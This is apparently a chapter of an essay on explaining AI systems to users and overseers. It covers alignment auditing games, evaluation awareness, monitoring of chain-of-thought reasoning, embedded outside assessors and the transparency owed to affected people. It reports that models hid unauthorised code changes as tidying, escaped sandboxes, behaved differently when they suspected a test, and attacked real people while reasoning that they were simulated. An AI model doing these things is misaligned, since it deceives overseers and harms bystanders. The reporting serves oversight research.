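Internal tools helped in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. With a tool that lists the model's active features, it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. But with either of two outside tools, it succeeded in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. When the investigator used many varied prompts to make the model write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the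 model and 14 on another.

AuditBench allows the investigator ten guesses, and every model in it has something to find. An investigator that always reports ten suspicions could therefore score well, but it would be useless for telling an overseer that a model is safe. An overseer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often an audit reports problems in a sound one, and AuditBench does not measure that. Siddiqui and colleagues left the same gap when they counted features only for true anomalies.

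Most of the planted behaviours are also more like habits than objectives. If researchers train a model to flatter people, an auditor who reports the flattery has found everything they planted. Marks and colleagues set a harder task, because their teams had to find the single aim that explained many odd habits.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

All the results from these games depend on faults that researchers planted, a limitation that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. They fine-tuned each model on a narrow set of examples, and Minder and colleagues had found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. An objective that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might be spread through the model and leave no such trace.

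Another reason for doubt is that the AuditBench models readily described their own behaviour before the concealment training, so the information was there for a good prompt to draw out. Other models may have faults they cannot describe. In a personal note on *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), Jordan Taylor of UK AISI wrote that such faults are usually much harder to catch, and gave isolated back doors as an example. The bail model would be such a case. Questioning it would not help if nothing in the model connected its back door with questions about back doors.

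Researchers plant objectives in models because nobody can score an audit without knowing the right answer, and nobody knows it for natural objectives. Koh and Liang planted faults in their data for the same reason. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to reduce the problems with artificial objectives by varying how they trained the models. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment. On that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The researchers say they do not know which group best resembles future models, and conclude that a tool should be shown to work on many kinds.

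This is a good defence of using planted objectives to reject tools, because a tool that cannot find a planted habit is unlikely to find a subtler one. The same argument is a much weaker defence of using any success rate as a forecast. An overseer cannot take 58 percent, or even 22 percent, as the chance that an audit of a new commercial model would reveal an objective that arose on its own.

A planted behaviour can also be so faint that an auditor who misses it has not necessarily failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the comparison model. Only seven passed. This finding may not apply to the larger Llama models that produced AuditBench's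 main results, because they all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama.

### Audits of commercial models

Developers now report audits of their own models in *system cards*, long documents that accompany a release. Anthropic runs an "automated behavioral audit" on each new Claude model and compares the results with those of earlier models. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than one of its Opus models on overall misaligned behaviour. Such a comparison describes what a model did in the situations the audit created, so whether a hidden objective lay behind that behaviour has to be inferred.

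Developers made that inference about Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an early version of the model inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it should not have been able to reach. It then removed the code and described the removal as harmless tidying. But internal measurements showed that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool that translates activations into English labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection".

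In this case, internal evidence contradicted a model's explanation, and no researcher had planted the fault, which makes the case a valuable supplement to the games. However, a program generated the English label, which can be plausible without being faithful. Several signs that agree are more convincing than the label alone, but the strongest evidence is the record of what the model did to the file.

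Anthropic was "fairly confident" that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. The distinction matters to an overseer because rule-breaking to finish a task tends to appear during that task, so testers can provoke it with difficult tasks. An unrelated goal might not appear until a situation that no tester thought of. Transformer reports that the final version appeared to behave better.

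One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The report bases this claim partly on an audit, the alignment assessment. Its other three arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and how Anthropic trained these particular models. The report treats each argument alone as supporting no more than "unlikely", so "very unlikely" depends on combining them.

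That is reasonable if the arguments can fail separately. They may not be fully independent, because confidence in earlier models presumably rests partly on earlier audits. If a model can recognise an audit and change its behaviour, that could weaken the first argument as well as the fourth. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

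### Models that suspect they are being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may write that it suspects a test, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its internal activations. In its June 2026 system cards, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than earlier models did, and that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it did not always put into words.

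An audit can lose its value in this way without any deliberate deception. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 percent of situations it takes to be real and in 1 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 43 percent of an audit's scenarios as tests, the audit will find bad behaviour in about 6.1 percent of all the scenarios. If a later version recognises 90 percent, the figure will fall to 1.9 percent, even though the model's behaviour in real use is the same.

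Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than Anthropic's other recent models that it suspected it was being tested. Better training may well explain most of the fall, but these figures cannot rule out that the models got better at recognising tests. Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing also on monitoring during training, internal transcripts,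 outside testing and interpretability research.

Anthropic has tried to find out how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 the extent to which the model's internal state represents the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the measurements link this state to a particular choice the model made. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that reached that score, which was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2.

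The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, worse, or differently in a way that does not matter. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader of the system card can tell that the audit is less reliable, but not whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it appears.

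A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse, because it can treat the belief that a situation is only a test as a reason for doing harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated parts of the test, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so.

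The belief does not fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 also often attacked in versions where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who accepted its written reasoning would have attributed the incident to an honest mistake about what was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

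To measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its apparent belief that it is being tested, researchers can change that belief and keep the situation the same. In 2025, Hua and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of models that recognise tests so that the models would act as if they were in ordinary use. If behaviour gets worse after such an adjustment, the original audit underestimated how badly the model behaves. But an internal adjustment can have other effects, and in AuditBench one meant to increase honesty produced false confessions.

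If tests become less informative, overseers will depend more on watching models at work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, similar to what Weller had proposed to study in 2015, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. This works only while the reasoning is readable and reflects what the agent is doing. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's May report, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, had already warned that models' recognition of tests threatened the validity of some alignment audits. Taylor and colleagues regarded methods that look inside a model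 as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for what overseers stand to lose elsewhere.

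## Whether users and overseers need different explanations

An office worker waiting for a parcel has no use for an alignment audit, and a safety officer would learn little from one robot's account of one journey. Contrasts like this support an argument that explaining a system to users and explaining it to overseers are separate subjects:

1. Users and overseers ask different questions.
2. An explanation that satisfies one group can mislead the other.
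3. Therefore research on explaining systems to users does little for oversight.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing researchers learn about how users read explanations applies to overseers. But users and overseers can misread explanations in the same way even when they ask different questions.

### Changing the level of detail

The same system can sometimes answer people with different questions, as CoBot's adjustable narrations showed. In *Explainable AI*, Davey (2017) reports similar views from Dan Weld, a computer scientist who held another of the 2015 grants. Weld said different audiences want different levels of detail, and that it is hard to judge which simplifications are acceptable.

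Weld's solution was to let people converse with the system. A program that recognises a toucan may only need to say that the bird has a huge, colourful bill, but people will want a fuller explanation of a medical diagnosis or a financial trade. Davey compares the exchange to one between a teacher and a student, who discuss what the student has learned and go into detail where necessary. Each question the person asks determines what the system explains next. Weld wanted people to use these conversations to find mistakes in a system's reasoning, learn why it made them and work towards correcting them.

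*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) formalizes such an exchange. Two agents, one of which may be a person, send each other predictions and explanations, and each reply is labelled as ratifying, refuting, revising or rejecting what came before. An agent's messages count as intelligible if the other agent never simply rejects them. A doctor can therefore refute a diagnosis and continue the exchange, and the explanation still counts as intelligible, whereas a satisfaction rating might record only the disagreement. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) applies the scheme to people and language models. The labels record only how the recipient responded, so they cannot establish that an explanation was faithful.

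Changing the level of detail works only when everyone wants a version of the same account. The safety officer cannot independently check the robot's reports through conversation, however long it lasts.

Weld also suggested a partial answer to this problem, a second AI system that would probe a finished model, find where it fails, and discuss those failures with the user. For example, a classifier trained only on brown and black dogs may label a white dog "not a dog" with high confidence. The classifier cannot warn anyone about this mistake, but a second system that had tested it might. A doctor using diagnostic software would then have evidence that did not come from the software, which an overseer would also want.

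Weld also proposed that a system should ask a person before carrying out an unusual plan. Whoever approves or refuses the plan is acting as an overseer, even if they are otherwise an ordinary user. So although users and overseers often ask different questions, the same person may need to ask both kinds.

### Who reads an explanation and who benefits

In his 2017 paper on the challenges of transparency, Weller distinguished eight kinds by their audience and purpose. He did not credit his 2015 grant in the paper.

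| Kind | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Find out what works and what fails, to debug or improve the system |
| 2 | User | Get a sense of what the system does and why, predict it in new circumstances, and come to trust it |
| 3 | Society | Understand the technology's strengths and limits and overcome fear of the unknown |
| 4 | User | Understand one decision well enough to check and challenge it |
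| 5 | Expert, perhaps a regulator | Audit a decision in detail, especially after something has gone wrong |
| 6 | Not named | Monitor the system and test it against safety standards |
| 7 | User | Feel comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system |
| 8 | User | Take some action, such as buying a product |

Weller distinguished the audience for an explanation from those who benefit from it. He thought that kinds 1 to 6 benefit society broadly if the explanations are faithful, while kinds 7 and 8 benefit the deployer, the company that puts the system into use. A deployer can serve its own ends even with a faithful explanation, by choosing the most convenient of many true ones.

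A user who wants to contest a refused loan needs a faithful explanation as much as an accident investigator does, and a company could soothe a regulator with the same methods it uses on customers. This weakens the claim that explanations that satisfy users will mislead overseers. The risk of being misled depends heavily on the interests of whoever supplies the explanation.

Weller illustrated the risk with a study by Langer and colleagues in which researchers asked to jump a queue for a photocopier. Their requests succeeded 60 percent of the time when they gave no reason, 93 percent when they gave an empty reason, and 94 percent when they gave a real one. Weller worried that deployers might use empty explanations in the same way.

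He also described cases in which true information does harm without misleading anyone. One is *Braess's paradox*, in which opening a road slows every driver down. Six cars travel from s to t, some through u and the others through v. The roads from s to u and from v to t are narrow, and each takes 10x minutes when x cars use it. The roads from s to v and from u to t are wide but long, and each takes 50 + x minutes.

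1. At first, three cars take each route, and every journey lasts 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.
2. The drivers then learn of a hidden road from u to v, which takes 10 + x minutes. A driver who had been going through u uses it to reach the second narrow road. The journey now lasts 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, a saving of two.
3. The second narrow road now carries four cars instead of three, so the journey through v alone takes 93 minutes. One of the drivers on that route switches to the hidden road and gets there in 92.
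4. Two cars now use each of the three possible routes. Every journey takes 92 minutes, and nobody can shorten theirs by switching.

Everyone has lost nine minutes by learning a true fact about the road. A traffic authority could have known it without causing this harm, because it would be trying to reduce delays for everyone. The case gives some support to sharing certain facts only with overseers. But the drivers lost time because they were competing for the same roads, whereas a patient who learns the reason for a diagnosis does not usually make other patients worse off.

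### Overseers can misread explanations too

Even a faithful finding can't help an overseer who misunderstands it or trusts it too much, so the experiments on over-trust, such as the one with law students and a biased bail model, also apply to overseers.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how much experts can depend on explanations. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the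 agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, or left out key details.

The investigators had far more access and expertise than an ordinary user, but they still had to read explanations written by AI systems and decide which to believe. Kim and colleagues had studied a similar problem by testing whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Research on users can therefore help overseers if it measures what readers notice, miss and wrongly accept. The effects may differ in size for investigators, because they have more time and knowledge than online workers answering quiz questions.

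Satisfaction ratings carry over much less well. Weller suggested a better measure for both groups, which is how much a limited amount of explanation improves the recipient's performance on a task. For example, a chess beginner might play better after hearing "try to control the center", and nobody would need to measure the beginner's understanding directly. For an overseer, the task could be finding faults planted in some models, with other models left sound to test for false alarms.

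### Summaries for users and full reasoning for monitors

Some developers now give users and overseers different accounts of the same reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the full chain of thought. With Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning, which it said was necessary about 5 percent of the time.

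OpenAI argued that monitors need reasoning that training has not adjusted to suit users or company policy, but it did not want to show that reasoning directly to users. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. Anthropic's documentation for programmers mentioned preventing misuse.

A year later, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) showed how much safety research depends on the full text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two models to read and reason about rules against covert actions before acting. The rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the results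 relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave an outside evaluator, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI does not appear to think this kind of monitoring will be enough in the future. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development until developers reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

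The best reason to give users and overseers different explanations is the argument about training. If users complained about a model's reasoning and the developer trained the model to please them, it might only learn to leave out what they disliked, as with the loophole that raters penalise a model for mentioning. But this is an argument against training the reasoning to please readers. A developer could still show users the full reasoning and leave it out of training, although complaints would make that harder to keep doing. People who run open-weight models can already read the full reasoning.

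Competitive advantage is a different sort of reason because it mainly benefits the developer. The summary may still be the better explanation for most users, who would not read pages of rough working, but they lose the chance to check it against the full reasoning. If the full reasoning acknowledges a decisive hint in 60 of 100 cases and the summary keeps half of those acknowledgements, users will learn about the hint in only 30. Developers could measure this loss by planting hints and counting how many reach the summary. Even a perfect summary would lack anything the full reasoning left out.

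### Assessors inside the companies

The developers' own staff still make most decisions about whether to train or release a model, though government institutes also test some systems. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. Early access had helped CAISI's staff understand how the parts of the system worked together.

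Since October 2026, some outside assessors have worked inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show the evidence to evaluators, who could publish reasoned conclusions.

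CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public but may not reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval before it publishes.

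Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it called the parallel imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that METR's team has no power to stop a system, which makes it closer to an adviser whom the developer cannot easily silence than to an overseer. A month before the announcement, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

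OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run |
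| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal computation of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the task. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. Goodfire's work mostly serves developers, although the company also plans to publish findings.

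Critics have compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

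Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, partly remedy this by letting Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

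An assessor's report is an explanation for people who cannot inspect the system. On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was separate from the embedded team's work. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

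Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He may be right, but the public can then judge whether METR's account is clear and has to take most of the rest on trust, much as the office worker does with the robot.

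### Affected people as a safeguard

One reason for transparency to users, apart from comfort or acceptance, is that people affected by a decision often know facts about their own case that no overseer has. Suppose software rates a prisoner as likely to reoffend because of two missed court dates, and one of them belongs to another man with the same name. An audit could find the software accurate on average and miss the mistake. The prisoner could spot it at once if someone told him the real reason for the rating.

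Weller discussed COMPAS, a commercial system that helps American judges predict whether prisoners will commit further crimes. He thought a prisoner should at least receive an explanation that makes a meaningful challenge possible. A prisoner can challenge an error such as a wrong court date without seeing all the code and data. Weller was more doubtful about publishing these, because doing so could help people game the system, discourage companies from developing new ones and expose private information.

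Affected people are also independent in a way that assessors may not be, because the company does not choose them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which covers what companies disclose about their models, treats transparency as a prerequisite for public accountability. It warns, however, of "transparency-washing", in which disclosure creates an illusion of progress and distracts from harder questions.

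Disclosure alone may not give people what they need to protect themselves. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) argues that seeing a system is different from understanding it, and that needs vary greatly between groups and settings. It also points out that matters outside the software can be obscure, such as an algorithm's public purpose, the contract terms on who owns the data, and the plans for checking that the algorithm works. A resident with a complaint about a city's software may find the contract more useful than a heat map.

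Some faults don't show up in any single case, so individual challenges will miss them. If the software overestimates the risk for one group of prisoners by a few percentage points, each of those prisoners may still receive an explanation that is true and looks reasonable. Only someone who can compare many records, such as an auditor, will find the pattern. The auditor and the prisoner with the wrong court date are looking for different errors, so neither can replace the other.

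Weller warned against treating transparency as an end in itself. If self-driving cars pass demanding safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, he thought it might make sense to use them without fully understanding them. That reasoning only works if failures can be counted. Car crashes are easy to notice, but when software wrongly keeps someone in prison, the records can't directly show that he would have committed no crime if released. The prisoner may be the only person with both the knowledge and the motive to dispute the reasons for the decision.
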